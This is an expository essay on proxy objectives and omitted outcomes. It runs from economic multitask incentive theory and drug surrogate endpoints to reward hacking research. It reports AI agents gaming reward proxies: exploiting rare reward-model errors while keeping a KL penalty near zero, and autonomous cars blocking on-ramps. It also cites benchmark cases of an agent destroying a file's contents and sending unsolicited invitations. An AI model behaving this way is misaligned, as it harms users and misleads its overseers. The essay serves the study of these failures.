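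If creative thinking were worth more than 2 per unit, the formula would make the bonus negative, and the school would penalize good test results. A teacher could then get students to fail on purpose. When a worker can lower the measure without effort, the employer may do best by offering no incentive.

### When any bonus is too much

Competition between tasks for a worker's effort is strongest when the worker cares only about total effort. On a fixed wage, such a worker has no preference between tasks and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. With even a tiny bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all the effort into that task.

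Holmström and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward contractors for finishing on time, even though late completion is common and disruptive. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. If the job would be worthless without them, a fixed price with no bonus is best, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which fits the theory because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes partway through a job could also explain the lack of rewards, since such changes would void a deadline clause.

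An employer can also separate the tasks. Holmström and Milgrom find it best to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the others into another. This works only if the tasks can be split between people. One teacher could teach basic skills and another creative thinking, but a contractor can hardly leave attention to detail to somebody else.

### When efforts do not compete

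A measure can misdirect effort even when the tasks don't compete. George Baker studied this in a 1992 paper on incentive contracts and again in a later multitask model. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. A simple version without risk is enough to show what distortion does.

Let a be a list of the agent's efforts, one for each task. The principal receives f·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its true worth. The measure is g·a, which weights the same efforts differently. The cost of effort is half the squared length of a, or ½(a₁² + a₂²) for two tasks. This formula has no term that links the tasks, so working harder at one doesn't make the other more costly.

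If the principal pays b per unit of the measure, the agent chooses a to maximize b(g·a) − ½(a·a). The solution is a = bg, so the agent's effort always points in the direction of the measure, and the principal controls only how much of it there is. The surplus is then b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g), which is largest when

b = (f·g)/(g·g).

Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit but the measure includes only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best b is 1, and the agent chooses a = (1, 0). The principal gets 1 unit of value at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. With a perfect measure, g = (1, 1), the best b is still 1, but the agent chooses a = (1, 1) and the surplus is 2 − 1 = 1.

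The incomplete measure therefore loses half of the possible surplus. But without any incentive, the agent would have put no effort into either task, and the surplus would have been zero. If the principal paid far too much, say b = 2, the agent would overwork the measured task and the surplus would fall to zero, but the unmeasured task would be no worse than before.

### Neglect and destruction

In Baker's setting, the agent neglects the unmeasured task, which gets less effort than the principal would like but no less than it would have had without the incentive. In the teacher example, the bonus reduces effort on creative thinking from 1 to 0, so the school loses something it already had. It can't lose more than that, because a teacher can withdraw only the effort that was there to begin with. In the resource model, the only limit on the loss is the outcome's lower bound.

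Neglect can destroy an outcome that needs upkeep. One of Holmström and Milgrom's examples is a production worker who is paid by the piece and takes too little care of the machines. The machines wear out, though the worker never meant to damage them. Community well-being on a platform probably needs upkeep too, since somebody has to keep removing abuse. A recommender that contributed nothing to moderation could let a community deteriorate without gaining from the deterioration.

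An agent can also do direct damage if a harmful action raises the measure. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the example of Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Suppose that real and phony accounts are equally easy to open and count equally toward the measure, so g = (1, 1), but that a phony account does as much harm as a real one does good, so f = (1, −1). Then f·g is zero, and so is the best bonus. If the bank pays a bonus of 1 anyway, its staff will open one phony account for every real one. The harm cancels the good and the effort is wasted, so the bank ends up worse off than with no incentive, even though the two kinds of effort don't compete.

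An objective that leads only to neglect may still be worth using, as in the case with a surplus of 0.5. Whether to use one that leads to destruction depends on what Neth calls actual proxy loss.

### A test in Chinese factories

A bonus for quantity should lower quality if tasks compete, as Holmström and Milgrom assume, but leave it unchanged if they don't, as in the version of Baker's model above. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested these predictions in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), with 126 workers at five firms in China's Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packaging alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules.

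The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every worker's output. The secrecy mattered because workers who know their quality is being checked have a reason to maintain it even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

Each session began with a baseline period, usually a day. Half of the workers, chosen at random, then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups switched letters in the next period. The targets averaged 24% above baseline productivity, and the bonuses were roughly 40% of base pay.

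Workers produced 16.2% more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, and their defect rate was 72.4% higher. The defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, so a rate of 2%, for example, would have risen to about 3.4%. Hong and colleagues did not assess whether the additional output was worth the additional defects.

The effect depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers.

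| Usual pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workers on piece rates were already close to their limit before the experiment, so a further bonus could change little. Quality may therefore have suffered long before, and the absence of a new decline doesn't mean that piece rates are harmless. In the version published three years later under the same title, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report that the trade of quality for quantity is statistically significant only for workers on a flat rate.

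The results for workers on hourly wages support the competing-tasks model, since the quality of their work fell rather than staying the same. Earlier studies had found weaker effects or none, and Hong and colleagues suspect this is because employers in many of those studies could observe quality. An experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, found no loss of quality from a bonus for quantity. Similarly, when a journal paid its referees to meet deadlines, their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, stayed as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

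### From workers to AI systems

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's argument to AI. It uses "reward hacking" more broadly than Amodei and colleagues did, to mean any shift of effort toward the qualities that an evaluation measures.

They begin with four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher should deny: the system's output has several qualities, the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than the output has qualities, the system's behavior responds to the evaluation, and the system has limited resources to divide among the qualities. They later add a fifth assumption, about tools.

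Wang and Huang's proof also needs a less obvious assumption, that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. The weights depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the evaluation drives behavior, as opposed to the principal's aims, which the system has partly absorbed. A quality that the evaluation covers has weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the reward and w is its worth to the principal, while a quality that the evaluation ignores has weight (1 − λ)w. They also assume that each quality has diminishing returns to effort.

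Their main proposition is that no unevaluated quality receives more effort than in the principal's ideal division, and that true value is lower than under that division. For example, suppose an assistant's reports should be accurate and readable, but only accuracy affects its reward. Both qualities have w = 1, accuracy has r = 1, and the level of each quality is twice the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal division splits effort equally and yields a true value of 2.83. With λ = 0.5, readability gets 20% of the effort and true value is 2.68. With λ = 0.9, readability gets 1% and true value is 2.19.

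These are losses compared with the ideal, like Neth's ideal proxy loss. The proposition establishes that readability is neglected, but not that it became worse during training or that the principal would have been better off without the system.

Wang and Huang also propose predicting which qualities will suffer by dividing each quality's weight in the system's behavior by its worth to the principal. Developers can calculate how strongly many reward models respond to each quality, but employers could rarely do this for a human worker's incentives. Wang and Huang argue, for example, that a system will flatter its users if human raters reward pleasing answers more than accurate ones, relative to what each is worth.

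The ratio is useful for comparing qualities, but Wang and Huang are wrong to say that an evaluated quality gets more than its ideal share of effort whenever r is greater than w. It can get less if the reward overweights another quality by more. Suppose that three qualities are equally valuable, with w = 1, and have reward weights of 1.4, 5 and 0. With λ = 0.5 and the same square-root returns, the first quality gets only 13% of the effort instead of its ideal third, because so much goes to the second.

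### More tools, more to evaluate

The fifth assumption concerns AI agents that use tools such as a search engine or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes search results to the database in the right form. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

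If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools involve at least 55 qualities and a hundred tools at least 5,050. A developer who can evaluate five qualities per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 (91%), but only 500 of the 5,050 (10%). Wang and Huang prove that the evaluated share approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

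Their conclusion that distortion must keep getting worse doesn't follow. If the evaluation covered no qualities, each would have weight (1 − λ)w, in proportion to its worth, and the agent would divide its effort ideally. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5 and equal weights, the loss is 5.1% of the ideal value when the evaluation covers half the qualities, but 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss could still grow if developers put more and more reward on the few qualities they can check, but that is an additional assumption.

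The number of scores an agent receives matters less than whether they change when a quality does. Wang and Huang argue that a developer cannot avoid counting qualities by scoring the agent's whole performance with a single number, since one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled. This is unconvincing, because true value in their own model is also one number, and an agent trained on it would have no reason to neglect anything. In practice, a single score may well miss a bad interaction between two tools because the judge grading the whole performance fails to notice it.

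Wang and Huang report no experiments on models, but they suggest one in which researchers give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. Until someone runs such tests, their predictions about AI agents rest on the mathematics and on the agents' resemblance to human workers.

### How far the resemblance goes

A trained system's tasks can compete for limited resources, even though the system earns no wage, doesn't get tired and has no savings to protect from bad luck. It has limited computation for each job and a limited *context*, the material it can take into account at once. Training also provides limited signal about what to improve. An assistant that must answer in 200 words has to choose between more detail and more caveats, and a coding agent that uses all its computation to pass tests has none left to make the code readable.

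However, some qualities take no extra effort, such as the readable captions in the recommender example. A polite answer doesn't have to be longer than a rude one, so Holmström and Milgrom's argument is no reason to expect rudeness.

The advice to use weak incentives is harder to apply to a system that simply maximizes its reward. Halving a teacher's bonus changes the teacher's behavior because the teacher weighs the bonus against the effort of earning it. The system has no such tradeoff, so halving every reward leaves its best course of action the same. For weak incentives to have an effect, the designer has to add something that competes with the reward, such as a penalty for departing from the system's earlier behavior, or limit optimization by stopping the search early.

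Weak incentives work for people partly because people do useful work without a bonus. A system that learns only from its reward has no such habits, so weakening the reward may just leave it doing little of anything. A language model is more like the teacher, because it learns from a large body of human writing before anyone rewards it and may write clearly without a reward for clarity. In Wang and Huang's model, the weight (1 − λ)w represents this unrewarded care. Developers would have to measure how much of it survives training.

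Another difference is that a teacher's day has a fixed length, while a developer can buy more computation. In the assistant example, readability gets 20% of the effort when λ is 0.5. If the developer multiplied the budget by 2.5, that 20% would give readability as much effort as the ideal division of the original budget. The assistant would still give readability too small a share, but its reports would be easier to read than before. Wang and Huang expect true value to rise with resources in this way until the agent becomes capable enough to gain by making its work harder to evaluate. They call this last step a conjecture because their proof of it is incomplete.

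## When an omitted outcome improves along with the proxy

In the recommender and teacher examples, scored and omitted outcomes compete for attention or effort, but many outcomes don't compete. A video that holds people's attention may also satisfy them, so a platform that scores only minutes watched can still increase satisfaction.

Suppose that, in the teacher example, practicing basic skills makes creative work easier instead of harder, so that the last term of the teacher's cost changes sign to −½xy. The teacher then adds half a unit of effort on creative thinking for every unit added on basic skills, even with no bonus for creative thinking. If the two are equally valuable, the best bonus for basic skills under Holmström and Milgrom's formula rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

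Designers rarely know a cost function like this one. They are more likely to have data in which the proxy and the omitted outcome rise and fall together. Whether that correlation protects the omitted outcome depends on how the agent raises the proxy.

### Choosing options and creating new ones

Suppose a platform has a large library of videos. A video's score, S, is the number of minutes people watch it, and Y is how satisfied they are afterwards. Both are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation 0.5. A video's expected satisfaction is then half its score. If the agent picks a video with a score of 3, the expected satisfaction is 1.5, and the chance that the video satisfies people more than average is about 96%.

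Harder selection continues to raise satisfaction. The top scorer among a thousand videos has an expected score of about 3.2 and an expected satisfaction of 1.6. An agent that could see satisfaction directly would find a video with a satisfaction of about 3.2, so the platform loses half of the possible gain by omitting satisfaction, but still ends up well above average.

Now suppose the agent takes an average video and adds autoplay, which keeps it running after viewers have fallen asleep. This could also raise the score to 3, but satisfaction would stay at 0, or fall if autoplay annoys people. The correlation in the library exists because some videos are better than others, and autoplay doesn't make a video better. Statisticians write the expected satisfaction of a video that already has a score of 3 as E[Y | S = 3], and the expected satisfaction after someone sets the score to 3 as E[Y |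 do(S = 3)]. We can estimate the first quantity from data on the existing library, but estimating the second also requires assumptions about what causes what.

Real systems often both choose among existing options and create new combinations of S and Y. A recommender that only ranks existing videos is choosing, but one that also controls autoplay or generates videos can create combinations that were not in the data. A causal influence diagram, which maps an agent's decisions and their effects, can help a designer find the ways a system could do this.

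### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug. It may take years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths, so they often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumor size. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate should let researchers test whether a treatment affects the true outcome by testing whether it affects the surrogate. The main condition he derived, usually called *Prentice's criterion*, is that among patients with the same surrogate value, the true outcome is statistically independent of the treatment. If the surrogate and the outcome have no hidden common cause, this implies that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

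A drug can raise a surrogate and still worsen the true outcome. Suppose each unit of the dose A raises the surrogate S by one, and a patient's surrogate would be zero without the drug, so S = A. If the true outcome is Y = 2S − 3A, where higher is better, then Y = −A, and each unit of the drug lowers the outcome by one.

| Patient | Dose A | Surrogate S | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, naturally low surrogate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
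| Untreated, naturally high surrogate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Treated, naturally low surrogate | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Among patients on the same dose A, those whose surrogate S is one unit higher have an outcome Y that is two units better. Among untreated patients, S predicts Y perfectly. But a doctor who gives the drug to raise S makes the patient worse off, because substituting S = A gives Y = −A. Each unit of the drug improves the outcome by 2 units through the surrogate and worsens it by 3 units through another route. Prentice's criterion fails here because the two patients with S = 1 have different outcomes.

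This is a case of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still worsens the outcome. A hidden common cause of S and Y can also produce it. So can a treatment that raises the surrogate for people who don't benefit from the increase while lowering it for others, even when Prentice's criterion holds. Suppose satisfaction equals minutes watched up to 10 minutes a day and then levels off. If a redesign moves half the viewers from 10 minutes to 20 and the other half from 10 to 8, average minutes rise from 10 to 14, but average satisfaction falls from 10 to 9. To rule this out, the redesign would have to shift the whole distribution of minutes upward, not just the average.

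The best-known example of a failed surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had extra beats but few or no symptoms. They first gave the patients drugs openly to see whether the drugs suppressed the extra beats. If a drug worked, they then randomly assigned the patient to receive either that drug or a placebo.

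The researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide in 1989, and Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were expected to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

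The trial randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so it is hard to blame the result on a failure to move the surrogate. The researchers found the harm because they counted deaths. A platform that never measures satisfaction could run the same kind of experiment on autoplay and see only that minutes went up.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

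| Variant | What goes wrong | On the video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | Some top-scoring videos are merely long |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds | The most-watched videos are compulsive rather than good |
| Causal | An intervention changes the relationship | Autoplay adds minutes without improving videos |
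| Adversarial | Another party with different goals exploits the proxy | Creators pad their videos to rank higher |

Regressional Goodhart explains why a score of 3 brings only 1.5 units of satisfaction in the library. It affects every imperfect proxy, but in this simple form the omitted outcome still improves, though less than the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it perhaps the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to correct for the noise.

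Extremal Goodhart can do more damage. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In the first, the designer has fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the observed range. In the second, the relationship changes at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure. The limited resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model create such a boundary. Suppose no video in the library example can have S² + Y² greater than 25. Almost every video is well inside this limit, so the correlation stays at about 0.5, but the limit matters a great deal near the maximum score.

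| Score S | Expected satisfaction Y |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 |

Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true value near the starting state. Minutes watched are locally valid here, and a designer who tested scores up to 4 would see no problem. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolating within the data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it. It warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as a system scales up.

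Manheim and Garrabrant list three places to intervene in causal Goodhart: a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, a step between the goal and the proxy, or the proxy itself. A teacher who changes students' grades intervenes on the proxy, which makes grades useless as a measure but doesn't reduce what the students have learned. This simple form of causal Goodhart therefore leaves the omitted outcome unchanged. The outcome falls only if the action also harms it in another way, as the heart drugs did.

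Their adversarial category includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The other party could be a creator on the platform. An AI agent given an incentive to raise the score could also fill this role, because it can look for causes of the score that its designer never considered.

Extremal and causal failures are therefore the most relevant to omitted outcomes, because either can make a harmless omission harmful even if nobody else games the score. But all four variants concern a relationship that breaks down, so they don't cover outcomes in the resource model that can fall without ever having been related to the score.

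### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A correlation that holds on average can still have exceptions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when improving a proxy can never lower true value. It compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if one available policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on true value. Otherwise, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no change of policy that raises it can lower true value.

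"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the designer scores the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more scored room, and at worst it leaves the kitchen dirty to do so, so true value can't fall. If the designer scores only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and true value can fall from 2 to 1. The paper's rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if all the omitted things together are less important than any single thing scored.

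This safety depends on the robot cleaning each room either always or never. Suppose it can also randomize, while the designer still scores only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and no other room, its expected score and expected true value are both 0.6. If it cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, its expected score is 0.5 and its expected true value is 1.5. The first policy scores higher but has much lower true value, so allowing randomization makes the proxy hackable.

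Skalse and colleagues prove that, under very general conditions, a proxy can rise while true value falls. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weigh these frequencies in genuinely different ways, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. An agent can make that change when its available policies include all the randomized ones, because it can then adjust its behavior slightly in any direction. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as true value does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

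It doesn't help to limit the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because the agent can still make small adjustments. With a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from true value, but a designer would need to know a good deal about true value to recognize it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, but they acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict. Under that definition, a policy that solves climate change but washes no dishes counts as evidence against a dishwashing reward, though no dishwashing robot would ever come across such a policy. Ad revenue is also a hackable proxy when it omits readable captions, because some policy raises revenue and makes captions harder to read. This holds even if the agent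 has no incentive to choose that policy over one that leaves the captions alone.

### Correlation under a reference policy

A less demanding standard is that optimizing the proxy should not leave the principal worse off than some existing way of behaving. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, as the comparison, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

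In one simulation, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and scores the cars on average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Cars that optimize average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp, so the correlation under normal driving gave almost no information about what would happen when the cars did.

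Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the base policy's. It is the average of (r − 1)² under the base policy, where r is the frequency of a combination of state and action under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy.

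The proof doesn't require the "true reward" to include everything the principal values, so the limit also applies to a single omitted outcome. In the library example, r is 0.5 and the base policy recommends videos at random. The table shows what happens if the agent gradually favors higher-scoring videos while the scores stay normally distributed with the same spread.

| Average score | χ² | Guaranteed change in satisfaction | Actual change |
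|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | at least +0.08 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1.72 | no worse than −0.27 | +0.5 |

The guarantee is conservative because it must hold for every policy with the same score and the same divergence, including policies that select the unsatisfying videos. With a correlation of only 0.5, it soon stops ruling out a loss.

The theorem also assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does, though it may do them more or less often. If ordinary drivers sometimes block ramps, the correlation already reflects the consequences, and the theorem accounts for them. If they never do, χ² is infinite for a policy that blocks ramps, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

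Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy to keep the agent close to familiar behavior. In their theory, the strength of the penalty is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Developers of language models already use a different penalty, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new and old probabilities of each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that similar actions can still lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, a policy gives only slightly less insulin each time than the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

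They tested the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
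| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy correlated with true reward in all five environments, but optimizing it alone always did worse than the base policy. Adding the χ² penalty reversed this. In the traffic and insulin environments, training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. It achieved only 11% in the pandemic environment, where the proxy omits the political consequences of some decisions. Staying close to familiar behavior prevented most of the damage there, but it gave the agent no information about those consequences.

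These figures use the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found for each method, judged by true reward. A designer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and couldn't calculate r directly either. The language model's "true reward" was also a stand-in, produced by a larger reward model than the one used as the proxy.

### When rare errors dominate the score

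The KL penalty has a weakness that depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this weakness in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where developers train a language model to score well on a reward model that has learned to predict people's ratings. They write the score as S = V + X, where V is true value and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

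Suppose the error has a heavy tail and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies the base policy almost all the time but produces outputs with errors above t slightly more often, with probability 10/t. Its average score rises by at least about 10, however large t is.

| Error threshold t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
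| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The agent can keep the gain while shrinking the KL penalty toward zero by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. True value barely changes, because the new policy almost always behaves like the old one and V has no heavy tail. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same strategy at t = 1,000 would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, and any sensible penalty would outweigh the gain.

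The last column suggests that the χ² penalty would stop this exploit, since the penalty grows as the errors become rarer. More generally, a policy cannot raise the average score by more than √χ² standard deviations. This bound offers no protection if the errors are so heavy-tailed that the score has no finite standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues' result requires an agent that can find the extreme outputs and raise their probability very precisely, but the agent doesn't have to produce anything the base policy never would. They think the problem may also arise when a designer caps the KL divergence. Once rare errors have made the score high, the agent can raise it further by making those errors more severe and letting ordinary quality slip back toward the base policy. Higher quality and more severe errors both use up the limited divergence, much as the outcomes in the resource model all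 draw on limited attention.

Choosing among existing options does not protect the omitted outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true value returns to the average as scores increase, because the highest-scoring options are then the ones with the largest errors. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as in a normal distribution, expected true value keeps rising, provided that true value has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Kwa and colleagues' "catastrophic" case is the weak kind, since the principal ends up with roughly what the base policy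 already provided.

The reassuring theorem assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true value, which is hard to justify when an outcome is omitted. If true value is the sum of a scored outcome S and an omitted outcome Y, the error is S − (S + Y) = −Y. Because Y is also part of true value, the error and true value are independent only in special cases, and the theorem doesn't apply outside them. Dependence doesn't have to cause harm, and in the original library example satisfaction rises with the score.

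Kwa and colleagues show with an example that weaker assumptions are not enough. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely when true value is between −1 and 1 and is always zero elsewhere. Options with extreme scores therefore come almost entirely from the middle range. Kwa and colleagues say expected true value approaches 0, but with their distributions it approaches 1, because options near the top of that range need slightly less error to reach a given score. With either limit, selecting harder eventually stops increasing expected true value.

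In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the scores of random text and of text from a chat model mostly looked light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, because producing the best example 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

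Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that true performance will improve along with the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in experiments that optimizing small reward models too far lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, so the outputs a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. They did not determine why the errors would depend on true value.

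## Which outcomes the agent can affect

An agent can harm an outcome omitted from its objective only if one of its available actions changes that outcome. A recommender that only ranks videos can't make captions harder to read. If the platform later lets it redesign the page, a redesign could make the captions harder to read, even though the objective hasn't changed.

Many of an agent's effects are indirect. For example, a ranking system selects what people read, which may change their opinions. A designer can start by drawing a causal diagram to find which outcomes the agent can affect and which of these effects would raise its score.

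### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a *causal influence diagram* as a graph with three types of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what the agent tries to maximize, and structure nodes are everything else, including outcomes. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and any other arrow shows that one node directly affects another. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

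In the recommender example, the agent decides which posts to show, and its utility is clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. Posts also affect users' opinions, which affect clicks. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its influence on that variable, separate from its other effects, changes its utility. This requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility, such as posts → opinions → clicks.

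Suppose the system can show 100 users either a calm post or a polarizing one.

| Post | Clicks from interest in the post | Extra clicks from changed opinions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Polarizing | 25 | 10 | 35 |

The system shows the polarizing post. If it showed this post but users' opinions stayed as they would have been after the calm one, clicks would fall from 35 to 25. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

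Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a path there can be no incentive. A path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the polarizing post made half of the users click more and the other half click less by the same amount, there would be no incentive even though the path still existed. A variable can also be useful to the agent but impossible for it to affect. The system would get more clicks if it could choose the opinions users held before they arrived, but no post can change those.

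Because the method uses no numbers, a designer can apply it before building anything, but can't use it to compare the strength of two incentives. Like Shi and Knox's procedure for choosing reward variables, it also requires the designer to know the arrows.

### Three routes to harm

The table shows how two omitted outcomes, content diversity and harassment of people who don't use the platform, fit into the recommender's diagram. The feed has a fixed number of slots, and familiar content usually gets more clicks than unfamiliar content.

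| Route | Arrows | Why harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Means to the score | posts → opinions → clicks | Changing opinions brings more clicks |
| Competition | posts → slots for familiar content → clicks; slots for familiar content → diversity | Each slot that goes to familiar content is lost to unfamiliar content |
| By-product | posts → harassment of non-users | Some posts that get clicks also provoke harassment |

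Neither diversity nor harassment has an arrow leading to clicks, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on either, but it can still make both worse. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their concept ignores side effects, even those that every optimal policy would cause.

Diversity competes with clicks for slots, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model. Harassment of non-users is more like the readable captions, because non-users can't click and the system gains nothing by harming or sparing them. Harder optimization could increase or reduce harassment, depending on which posts turn out to be popular.

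Tests of AI agents include examples of harm both as a means and as a by-product. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to append one file to another using a script that can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent empties the source file after copying it, so later runs have nothing to append. Destroying the file's contents is therefore a means of meeting the request.

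*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends unsolicited invitations to outside partners. The invitations don't help move the meeting, so any harm they do is a by-product.

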